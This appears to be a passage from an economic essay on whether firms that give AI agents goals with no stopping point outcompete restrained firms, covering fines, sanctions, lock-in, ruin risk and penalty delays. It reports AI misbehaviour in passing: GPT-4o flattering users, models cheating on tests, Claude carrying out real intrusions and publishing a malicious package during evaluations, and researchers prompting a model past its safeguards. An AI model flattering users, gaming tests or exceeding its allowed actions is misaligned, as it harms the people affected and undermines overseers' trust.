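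If careless development brought Anthropic an extra $500 million a year in profit, and a breach would bring the maximum fine of $1.95 billion, the chance of being fined would have to exceed about 26% a year to deter the company. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might hurt more than a fine. But for the small developer in the table, a fine of three quarters of its sales could mean bankruptcy.

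The more serious limitation for a restraint norm is that these fines apply only to companies that provide general-purpose models. The manufacturer, as a deployer, could tell its agent to cut costs without limit, and only its model supplier would be exposed to this penalty. The rules also concern risk, security and transparency, and don't penalize a deployer for setting a goal with no end point.

### When careful firms pay too

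So far the deterrence condition has assumed that only defectors risk a sanction. If a restrained firm risks the same sanction, it has less to gain by keeping to the norm. With p₁ as the defector's chance of a sanction and p₀ as the restrained firm's, the condition becomes

(p₁ − p₀)F > D.

If 20% of defectors incur a $50 million penalty each year, each defector's expected cost is $10 million a year. But if 15% of restrained firms incur the same penalty, defecting adds only $2.5 million to a firm's expected annual cost, which is too little to deter the manufacturer.

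The response to one company's conduct can spread to its industry, as in the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and in January regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

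xAI lost access to some markets for a few weeks, had to restrict a popular feature and acquired legal problems in several countries. Investors did not abandon it. On January 6, with the scandal already under way, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target. In February SpaceX bought it in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, although Musk controlled both companies, so this wasn't an outsider's judgment of its worth. By July, Ramp found that xAI's share of US business customers was growing at its fastest pace in a year, though it was still only 4%. These customers may have bought xAI's models for purposes unrelated to images, and the company might have grown faster without the scandal.

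An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on December 2, 2026. It applies to every provider, so even developers that had always blocked such images now have to make sure their safeguards satisfy the law, while xAI keeps whatever revenue and attention Grok gained earlier. The ban is badly targeted as a punishment for xAI, but it works much better as support for restraint, because developers that refuse to make such images no longer have to compete in Europe with companies that legally offer them.

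### When a sanction helps a rival

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

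Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the demonstration. If so, the government withdrew Fable 5 over an ability that rival products shared. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

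The order did hurt Anthropic. Hammond reports that it slowed the company's revenue growth in June. Card data in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* show Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI led while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Heeki Park, who works for Amazon's cloud business, argued in the newsletter heeki that the suspension created an opening for OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) thought that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might benefit.

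Any gain for rivals appears to have been small or brief. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had to start cautiously, because the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Ramp's figures imply that its share of business customers rose by more than a percentage point in June. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The share of AI-using businesses that paid for platforms offering open models rose by only 0.2 percentage points in July.

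The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and other suppliers were also restricted. A longer sanction on one company would give its customers time to switch to other developers. If they chose a less careful one, the sanction could increase the conduct it was meant to prevent.

The controls changed how Anthropic behaved, though sanctions can be effective and still target the wrong conduct. By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic lost sales every day the models were unavailable, so the controls may have produced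 concessions faster than a fine years later would have.

### When restraint brings the sanction

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises the possibility that p₀ can exceed p₁. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic kept both limits.

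On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would also restrict military contractors' dealings with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department.

The department argued that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. It said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and did not want a supplier to be able to veto military operations. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law does not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data about people. One can accept the department's right to choose another supplier and still object to the designation, which went well beyond ending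 a contract.

Critics said Anthropic lost business because it kept its limits, while OpenAI gained business by accepting the department's terms. OpenAI disputed this, saying its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the sanctions, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

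Other customers partly made up for the government's hostility. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps just after Trump's order. In May, Anthropic's share of business customers grew by 2.5 percentage points, though better products could explain that. Anthropic's limits covered what people may use a model for and did not require bounded goals, but a large customer could apply the same pressure to a restraint norm by refusing to buy agents that stop at a sufficient result. A small supplier with one dominant customer would find that pressure much harder to resist than Anthropic did.

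### Where pressure has changed behaviour

Companies do respond to criticism, sometimes within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly using data from users' thumbs-up ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Users posted examples and mocked them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. This is close to the kind of failure a maximizing agent might produce, because optimizing a proxy for user satisfaction had made the product worse. OpenAI responded by planning to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, so it continued to optimize, but with an improved proxy.

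OpenAI also revised its Pentagon agreement within days of signing it, after users and employees objected. It added more explicit language against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In late 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, faced lawsuits from the families of teenagers and scrutiny from regulators, and it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It gave up part of its market, which is much closer to what a restraint norm would require than OpenAI's revision was.

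The prospect of regulation can influence companies before anyone punishes them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, when most such measures were still voluntary. Park suspected that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because it had learned from Anthropic's suspension, but the government's request is enough to explain the staged release.

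However, not every company fears fines. In March 2026, a week before Australia began requiring AI services to keep explicit content from under-18s, a review reported by Reuters found that over half of the services had not publicly committed to comply. *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026) reports that they risked fines of up to A$49.5 million. Some may have been preparing to comply without announcing it, but others may have doubted that the country's internet regulator would ever penalize them.

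The companies that changed course were mostly famous, and the public could see what their products had done. A manufacturer's purchasing agent works out of public sight. If it drives a small supplier into bankruptcy, the supplier's owner may blame a hard bargain or a bad year, and the manufacturer's customers will probably never hear about it. The manufacturer would face a similar risk only if someone kept records of its agent's instructions and gave the supplier or a regulator the right to see them.

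## Do a defector's gains compound into a lasting lead?

Suppose no customer or regulator ever investigates the manufacturer's purchasing agent, and the manufacturer keeps its net advantage of $4 million a year. It will be richer than a restrained competitor, but it will keep pulling ahead only if the advantage grows with the company.

Suppose two manufacturers are each worth $50 million and grow by 20% a year. One defects and reinvests what it gains by defecting, which is $4 million in the first year. If the gain stays at $4 million a year, the defector has 57% of their combined capital after ten years. Its share can never exceed 58.3%, because the gain shrinks relative to the company's capital. If the gain instead stays at 8% of the defector's capital, the defector grows by 28% a year. It then has 66% after ten years, and its share keeps rising.

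### From profit to a lead

The simplest way to make an advantage grow is to reinvest the gains. The manufacturer could buy its agent more computing power, hire engineers or build another factory. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of Samsung, which led several generations of memory chips. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it dominated the market and had few rivals to undercut it, and used them to reach the next generation first. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a similar loop among AI developers, in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI.

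An agent also collects data as it works. Every order shows the manufacturer's agent which suppliers will accept which price, and a rival that starts later lacks this history. But this lead may be modest, because Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns to data.

Customers may stay with the defector because leaving is expensive. If a carmaker has spent months testing and approving the defector's valves, a competitor has to offer more than a slightly lower price. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, are an even stronger reason to stay, but they exist only for some products, such as an online marketplace for valves, and not for the valves themselves.

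Success can also make capital cheaper. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so investors got about 5% of the company (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). At half the valuation, Anthropic would have had to give up about twice as much. A profitable defector would have the same advantage over a restrained competitor, unless investors noticed the extra risk and paid less for the defector's shares.

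### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models products that become more attractive as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology slightly better for later buyers.

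Suppose each buyer initially values their favourite technology, A or B, 2 points more than the other, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Until one technology is more than 20 purchases ahead, buyers choose their favourite, and the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, as if decided by a coin toss. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so B is never bought again.

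If A and B start level, each has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 buyers on average for one of them to win. If A starts 7 purchases ahead, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds. So a defector that used its extra profit to attract a few early customers could improve its odds in a market of hundreds of buyers, even with a product no better than its rival's.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that the result is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies. In the example, when A is 21 purchases ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 points would be enough for the next buyer who prefers B to choose B. A hundred purchases later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10 points. Expectations can also make lock-in more likely, since a buyer who thinks A will win has another reason to choose it.

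Many businesses have diminishing returns instead. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. When returns diminish, competing technologies tend to share the market. Maximizing purchasing agents could easily have diminishing returns too, since defectors compete for the same suppliers' discounts. Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies or can set their prices. Real firms can cut prices to win early buyers, which strengthens lock-in, or copy the leader's product, which weakens it.

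### Growth and ruin

So far the defector has always survived, but a maximizing agent can destroy the company that uses it. Suppose two firms start with equal capital, and the defector grows by 30% a year while its restrained rival grows by 20%. After ten years the defector has 13.8 times its starting capital and the rival 6.2 times, so the defector holds 69% of their combined capital.

Now give the defector a fixed chance each year of losing everything. Its expected capital after ten years is

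(1.3 × (1 − p))¹⁰,

where p is the yearly chance of ruin.

| Defector's yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving ten years | Capital if it survives | Expected capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 5% | 60% | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| 7.7% | 45% | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 35% | 13.8 | 4.8 |

The restrained firm's capital is 6.2 in every row. At a 10% annual chance of ruin, defecting yields less on average than restraint, and the defector will probably be ruined within ten years. But if it survives, it still holds 69% of the firms' combined capital.

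With many firms, this makes defection look more successful than it is. Suppose an industry starts with 100 defectors and 100 restrained firms, all the same size, and each defector has a 10% chance of ruin every year. After ten years about 35 defectors remain, and they are the largest firms in the industry. Someone who studied only the top ten firms would see only defectors, yet defectors as a group hold just 44% of the industry's capital, down from half at the start.

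The calculation assumes that restrained firms grow by 20% regardless of what defectors do. If competition from defectors cut that growth to 10%, the break-even chance of ruin would rise from 7.7% to about 15%. A 10% chance of ruin would then be worth taking, even though defection would be no safer. If restrained firms took over the customers of ruined defectors, restraint would do better than the table shows.

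### The pioneers that disappeared

Research on companies that enter a market first made much the same mistake. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the theory and evidence. A first mover can gain a technological lead, claim scarce resources and win customers who would find it costly to switch. But followers can benefit from the first mover's spending, wait until it is clear what customers want, or arrive with a newer technology while the first mover is slow to adapt.

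Researchers usually identified market pioneers in hindsight, after many of the real ones had failed. Golder and Tellis instead searched old books and periodicals to find the first sellers of 36 kinds of product. As Lieberman and Montgomery recount in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), 47% of these pioneers had failed, and their average market share was only 10%. Companies that became leaders early, but weren't necessarily first, had a failure rate of 8% and an average share of 28%.

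Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of Golder and Tellis's classifications. Xerox, for example, was counted as a latecomer to copying machines, but it arguably pioneered plain-paper copiers. Results also depended heavily on the choice of method. Vanderwerf and Mahon checked 90 published tests for first-mover advantage for four design features that might bias the result, such as measuring success by market share. They estimated that a test with none of these features had an 8% chance of finding an advantage, compared with 99% for a test with all four.

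In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". They seem to do especially badly when technology changes fast. European mobile phone companies that pioneered the second generation of networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third arrived.

These studies are about companies that entered new markets, whereas a defector uses a new method in an existing one, so they are a better guide to how a lead can persist or disappear than to how often a defector would fail. Even a temporary lead can end a restraint norm. In one large sample, pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. Restrained firms could go bankrupt long before such an advantage ended.

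### Does selection favour defectors?

Hendrycks argues that competition favours ruthless agents even if nobody wants one, because such agents spread when their owners grow or other companies copy them. Hendrycks also expects companies to loosen the limits on their agents gradually. If an agent has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, its company may start telling it only to "make another successful campaign".

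The industry of 200 firms shows that the argument depends on how agents spread. If they spread only because their owners grow, the outcome depends on the average result across all defectors, including those that fail. At a 10% annual chance of ruin, defectors lose ground and selection favours restraint, but at 5% they gain ground even though two in five of them fail within ten years.

If agents spread by imitation, defectors' average results may not matter. Managers can study the companies that still exist, and the largest of those in this industry are all defectors. A manager who copied them would be switching to a strategy with worse expected results. Defection could therefore spread even though it ruins most firms that try it, as long as new imitators replace the bankrupt ones. Something like this happened in the 1990s, when internet start-ups and their investors raced to be first without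 much thought about what would protect their lead.

Hendrycks would reply that the most successful agents won't take such risks, because they break rules only when they are likely to get away with it. This is plausible for small breaches, but the agent would need to judge the risk well, and its owner would struggle to check that judgement before the first disaster.

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition. He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both countries would be better off with fewer weapons and so have a common interest in an agreement. The second, harder problem arises when some values are better suited to winning. Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so nobody can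 offer it a better deal in return for slowing down.

Carlsmith writes mainly about the very distant future, including competition to colonize other galaxies. Unlike locusts, the owners of today's companies want profits in order to spend them, so they could accept a norm of restraint that left them all better off. But a company that expects to win the race has less reason to agree, and an agent with an unlimited goal may behave like a locust even if its owner is not one.

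### Can restrained firms copy what works?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason why ruthless agents might have no lasting advantage. The assumption is that a group of people could match any strategy that an AI with bad goals and similar resources could use to gain influence, and would gain a similar amount. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose only goal is paperclips. The utilitarian gathers resources in the same ways as the machine, then uses them for something better than paperclips.

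Wei Dai objected in a comment on Christiano's post that people make mistakes and might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to its users could repeat their mistakes. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful, and that its users would want it to acquire them even if they couldn't see why. But he also worried that people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

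Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The winning strategy may cause suffering that they care about and their rivals don't. Good agents may also have vulnerable people to protect, or lose time thinking carefully while a reckless competitor acts.

A restraint norm creates a similar handicap. The restrained manufacturer can copy everything the defector does except removing the stopping point from its agent's goal. If it copies that too, it keeps up with the defector, but one fewer company follows the norm. Strategy-stealing can therefore protect well-meaning companies without protecting restraint, and it may be the main way that defection spreads.

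The norm is safer if most of the defector's advantage comes from things a restrained firm can copy. The restrained manufacturer could buy the same AI model, use the suppliers the defector's agent discovered, and raise its savings target from 5% to 8%. In the growth example, suppose this raises its growth from 20% to 25% a year. The defector would then have 60% of their joint capital after ten years instead of 69%, and a 3.8% yearly chance of ruin would be enough to make defection a losing bet.

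Copying works best if it happens early. If the restrained firm takes two years to match the defector's 30% growth, the defector's share stops rising at 54%, but it doesn't fall back to half. The strategy-stealing assumption covers agents with similar resources, and a firm that has already fallen behind needs another advantage to catch up.

### Who leads the AI market?

Early gains do not always produce a lasting lead. You and Bye's figures imply that at the start of 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) was about $21 billion, compared with Anthropic's $9 billion. By August, OpenAI had reached more than $40 billion, but Anthropic had reached $65 billion. OpenAI's share of their combined revenue had fallen from about 70% to 38% in less than eight months. In the growth example, a lead of that size took ten years to build.

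OpenAI's sales then stopped growing, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its expectations. Forlini also reports that Google's new Neon model was gaining users and that Amazon had released its first open model, one that anyone can download and run. The revenue figures come from anonymous sources, and the companies may calculate them differently.

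The lead in performance also moves between developers. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, a Claude model had the best average in February, and an OpenAI model had the best in September, with an average almost twice as high.

Falling prices help explain why these leads are short. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls 13-fold each year. If the defector pays $1 million a year for an agent, a competitor could expect to pay about $77,000 for the same skill a year later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer are a year or less behind the frontier.

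The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leaders benefit from falling costs too, because the newest models are both smarter than older ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He therefore thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to. A developer can keep its lead if it keeps improving its models, but its existing models won't keep it ahead for long.

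Money seems to compound for the leading group as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold between January and August. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few companies could afford to match that. So the leaders can trade places every few months while it gets harder for newcomers to join them.

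OpenAI has also stayed in the race after falling behind. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, according to Landymore, and struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. But Forlini's source puts its reserves at $130 billion, which would last almost three years if it kept spending $45 billion a year more than it takes in, as it is expected to this year. Restrained firms with smaller reserves would have less time to recover from losing a lead.

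### Better models or maximizing agents?

The race between OpenAI and Anthropic shows what happens when one developer builds a better model, not when one deployer gives its agent an unlimited goal. Both companies sell to defectors and restrained firms, so their revenue doesn't show which customers told their agents when to stop.

You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's growth may have come from coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's recent difficulties seem to have little to do with recklessness. GPT-6.2 disappointed several early testers, although GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Neither company's fortunes are evidence that maximizing or restraint gives a company an advantage.

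The market evidence narrows down where a deployer's lasting lead could come from. If any firm can buy last year's best model at a small fraction of the price, a defector can't stay ahead just by having a good agent. It would have to use its early profits to get something rivals can't easily buy, such as customers on long contracts. A manufacturer that saved money on parts might keep its lead if it used the savings to drive a competitor out of business. Otherwise, it would probably lose that lead once others could save the same way.

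Cheaper models also make it more attractive to run an agent without a stopping point. GPT-6 Astra's simulated year of running a vending business cost $810 in fees. If a year of progress cut that to about $62, a deployer could afford to let the agent search for much smaller savings. Restrained firms would also save on fees, but an agent that never stops uses more computing power, so its deployer benefits more when the price of computing falls.

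No published evidence shows that using maximizing agents gave a company a lasting lead. The closest evidence comes from the German petrol stations, where a station gained no extra margin from pricing software if its only rival didn't use it, so the data showed no early profit that could compound.

A better study would need to follow many companies that use the same model under different instructions, and keep the ones that fail in its data. In the growth example, defection is a good bet at a 5% yearly chance of ruin and a bad one at 10%. Among 40 defectors observed for a year, about two should fail in the first case and four in the second, too small a difference to tell the cases apart. Among 400 defectors, the expected number of failures would be about 20 or 40.

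## What changes when gains come early and penalties late?

The manufacturer's purchasing agent saves money from the first invoice. A supplier it squeezes too hard may take a year to go bankrupt, and any lawsuit or investigation would take longer. The penalty lag is the time from a defector's first gains until it suffers a loss or sanction. Becker's condition omits this delay because it compares one year's gain with one year's risk of a fine.

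### The break-even penalty

Suppose defection brings in extra profit at a rate of 100 a year, growing at 30%, and the firm discounts future money at 10%. After T years an investigation ends the extra profit. With probability q, here one half, it also leads to a penalty F. The break-even penalty is the F at which the firm's expected gain from defecting is zero.

With continuous compounding, the extra profit after t years is 100e^(0.3t) a year. Discounting turns this into 100e^(0.3t) × e^(−0.1t) = 100e^(0.2t) in today's money. Adding it up from the start to year T gives the discounted gain,

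V = 100 × (e^(0.2T) − 1) / 0.2.

The expected penalty, also in today's money, is q × F × e^(−rT), where r is the discount rate. Setting the two equal gives

F = (e^(rT) / q) × V.

Dividing by q makes up for the offenders who escape, and multiplying by e^(rT) makes up for the delay. The first correction is standard in the theory of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell survey.

| Years until the penalty | Discounted gain | e^(rT)/q | Break-even penalty |
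|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 2.21 | 245 |
| 2 | 246 | 2.44 | 601 |
| 3 | 411 | 2.70 | 1,110 |
| 5 | 859 | 3.30 | 2,830 |

If 100 stands for the manufacturer's $4 million, the penalty has to be about $10 million if it comes after one year and about $113 million if it comes after five, which is more than twice the company's value when it defected.

Most of this increase comes from the profits a firm earns before anyone intervenes, and little of it comes from impatience. Even if the firm didn't discount the future at all, deterring it would take a penalty of about 2,320 after five years.

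This may be why research on individual offenders finds that delay matters less than the table suggests. Dušek and Traxler found that speeding tickets made drivers slow down immediately and persistently, with no robust difference between prompt and late tickets. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), a controlled experiment on delayed sanctions, found that deterrence did not simply weaken as the delay grew. People also differ in how much they discount the future. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), a model of drink-driving with a survey of 207 people, found a distinct group who did not discount the future at all.

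A defector keeps earning until someone stops it, whereas a driver gains nothing more from yesterday's speeding while waiting for the ticket. Dušek and Traxler found large "mechanical" benefits from prompt punishment because, if a ticket makes a driver slow down, an earlier ticket prevents more speeding.

### Customers who stay and managers who leave

So far the investigation has ended the gains, but a fine doesn't return the customers that the manufacturer won with its lower prices. Suppose the extra profit continues for another five years at the level it had reached, which is 448 a year if the penalty came after five years. On the day of the penalty, those future profits are worth K = 1,763. The break-even penalty is then

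F = (e^(rT) × V + K) / q = (1,416 + 1,763) / 0.5 ≈ 6,360.

For a penalty after one year, it rises from 245 to about 1,310. How long customers stay varies widely between industries. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any AI model so that they could switch. An AI developer might therefore lose its customers soon after losing its advantage, while a valve maker would probably keep a carmaker that had spent months approving its parts for years afterward.

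The law may not permit a large enough fine. The EU caps fines on large providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover. If a firm's extra profit is always 1% of its turnover, the maximum fine is three times its current yearly extra profit, or 405 after one year and 1,345 after five. At even odds of being fined, deterrence requires a fine of 245 after one year, which the regulator can impose, but 2,830 after five, which it can't. Even a firm certain to be fined after five years would come out slightly ahead, because it would take a fine of 1,416 to cancel its gains. At even odds, the maximum fine deters this firm only if it arrives within about 21 months. If the extra profit is 5% of turnover, the fine has to arrive within four months.

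The managers who decide whether to defect may have left by the time the penalty arrives. Suppose they receive 1% of the extra profit as a bonus and pay 1% of any penalty that arrives while they still work there. If they plan to leave after three years, a penalty after one year deters them as much as it deters the firm, but a penalty after five years costs them nothing, so they would defect even if that penalty were certain to destroy the company.

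| Case | Penalty needed after one year | Penalty needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| The gains end with the investigation | 245 | 2,830 |
| The extra profit lasts five more years | 1,310 | 6,360 |
| The law caps fines at 3% of turnover | 245 | 2,830, but the cap is 1,345 |
| The managers leave after three years | 245 | No penalty is large enough |

With a five-year lag, the managers' departures matter most in this example, because neither a bigger fine nor a higher cap would change their decision. With a one-year lag, neither the cap nor the departures make any difference, and whether the customers stay matters most.

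Managers may not know exactly when they will leave. If they leave at random times, after five years on average, they have only a 37% chance of still being there when a penalty arrives after five years. The break-even penalty is then about 4,480.

### How long is the lag for AI?

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model capability. From August 2025 to June 2026, a new model took the top position every 44 days on average. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model about every two months. Discovery and enforcement take much longer than either interval.

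| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From one top model to the next | 44 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email to the agency | 83 days |
| Anthropic's earliest known test intrusion to its discovery | about 3 months |
| The same intrusion to the European Commission's questions | about 6 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models to powers to enforce them | 1 year |
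| Original date of the EU's stand-alone high-risk duties to the new date | 16 months |

Most of the delay in finding Anthropic's intrusions came before anyone looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs, and by July 24 it had identified all three incidents. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. Epoch AI lists four new Claude models released between late May and July 24, the last on the day Anthropic finished identifying the incidents.

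Someone can also notice the harm long before anyone identifies who caused it. In one of the incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review.

The Commission sent its questions in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the new powers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU, Stanciuc reports. Even a formal investigation would be some way from a fine. If the gains in the example had started with the April intrusion, the 21 months in which a capped fine could deter would end in January 2028. An investigation that opened in January 2027 would have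 about a year to finish.

That may be optimistic. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first tool, with formal powers available when discussions aren't enough. Staffing could also slow enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

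A firm can also profit for years before the relevant law applies. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Duties for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure were due to start that same day. An amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the new date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2, 2028. If the recent pace continued, about eleven new top models would appear during the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems.

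The postponement matters for a restraint norm because the high-risk rules, unlike those for general-purpose models, also apply to deployers. But an agent that buys valves would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

These delays don't give a reliable estimate of the delay for a defecting deployer, because the intrusions happened during tests and the companies reported them voluntarily. A manufacturer making money from its agent would have less reason to search its own records for harm to suppliers.

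A long lag is also less serious if the gains don't last. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If competitors could copy within four months whatever made the defector's agent profitable, the extra profit would end then, no matter when the penalty came. The break-even penalty would be 76 if it came after one year and only 114 if it came after five. Copying that fast is realistic when the advantage comes from a better model, but an advantage from removing the stopping point can last much longer, because restrained firms can't copy it without giving up their restraint.

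### Bringing penalties forward

Incident reports can shorten the lag by showing others where to look. OpenAI's disclosure did this for Anthropic, which found within three days what it had missed for three months. But a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia, which had to wait 83 days for OpenAI's email, has been slow to report its own breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an audit examined 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. In 117 cases, or 71%, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it.

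An order to withdraw a product can take effect much sooner than a fine, and it ends the gains directly. The US order against Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. In the example, three days of extra profit come to less than 1, and the break-even penalty is about 1.6. The order won concessions within weeks, but a government that acts so fast has little time to check whether its reasons are sound.

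The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Using an existing law saves more time. As Help Net Security notes, the Commission opened its January 2026 investigation of X over Grok's sexualized images under the Digital Services Act. An investigation is not yet a penalty, but the Commission could start it without waiting for the ban written specifically for such tools, which took effect only in December.

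An insurer can charge for an accident before it happens. Suppose a maximizing agent adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that costs 4,000. An insurer that knew this would charge the defector at least 200 more a year, twice the initial extra profit. Managers who planned to leave in three years would still see the premium in this year's budget. But at 30% growth, the extra profit would pass 200 after about two years and four months, so the insurer would have to keep raising the premium as the agent took on more work. There is no good evidence yet that insurance restrains AI deployers in this way.

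A clawback takes back pay that a manager has already received. It targets the problem that mattered most in the five-year example, but recovering the bonuses isn't enough to deter defection. Managers who left after three years would have received bonuses of about 4.9, worth 4.1 in today's money. With an even chance of having to repay it all in year five, their expected repayment would be worth only 1.5 today. To deter them, the company would have to recover about 13.6, nearly three times what they had gained by defecting, so it would also need a claim on their other pay.

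The best evidence on clawbacks comes from accounting. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told the SEC to make listed companies recover executives' pay if it had been based on misstated financial results. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study, using data from 2019 to 2024, which found that companies affected by the rule strengthened their accounting and that chief executives' pay did not rise to compensate for the added risk. Michael Dambra of the University at Buffalo (2025) reports that some firms tied more of the chief executive's pay to measures covered by clawbacks.

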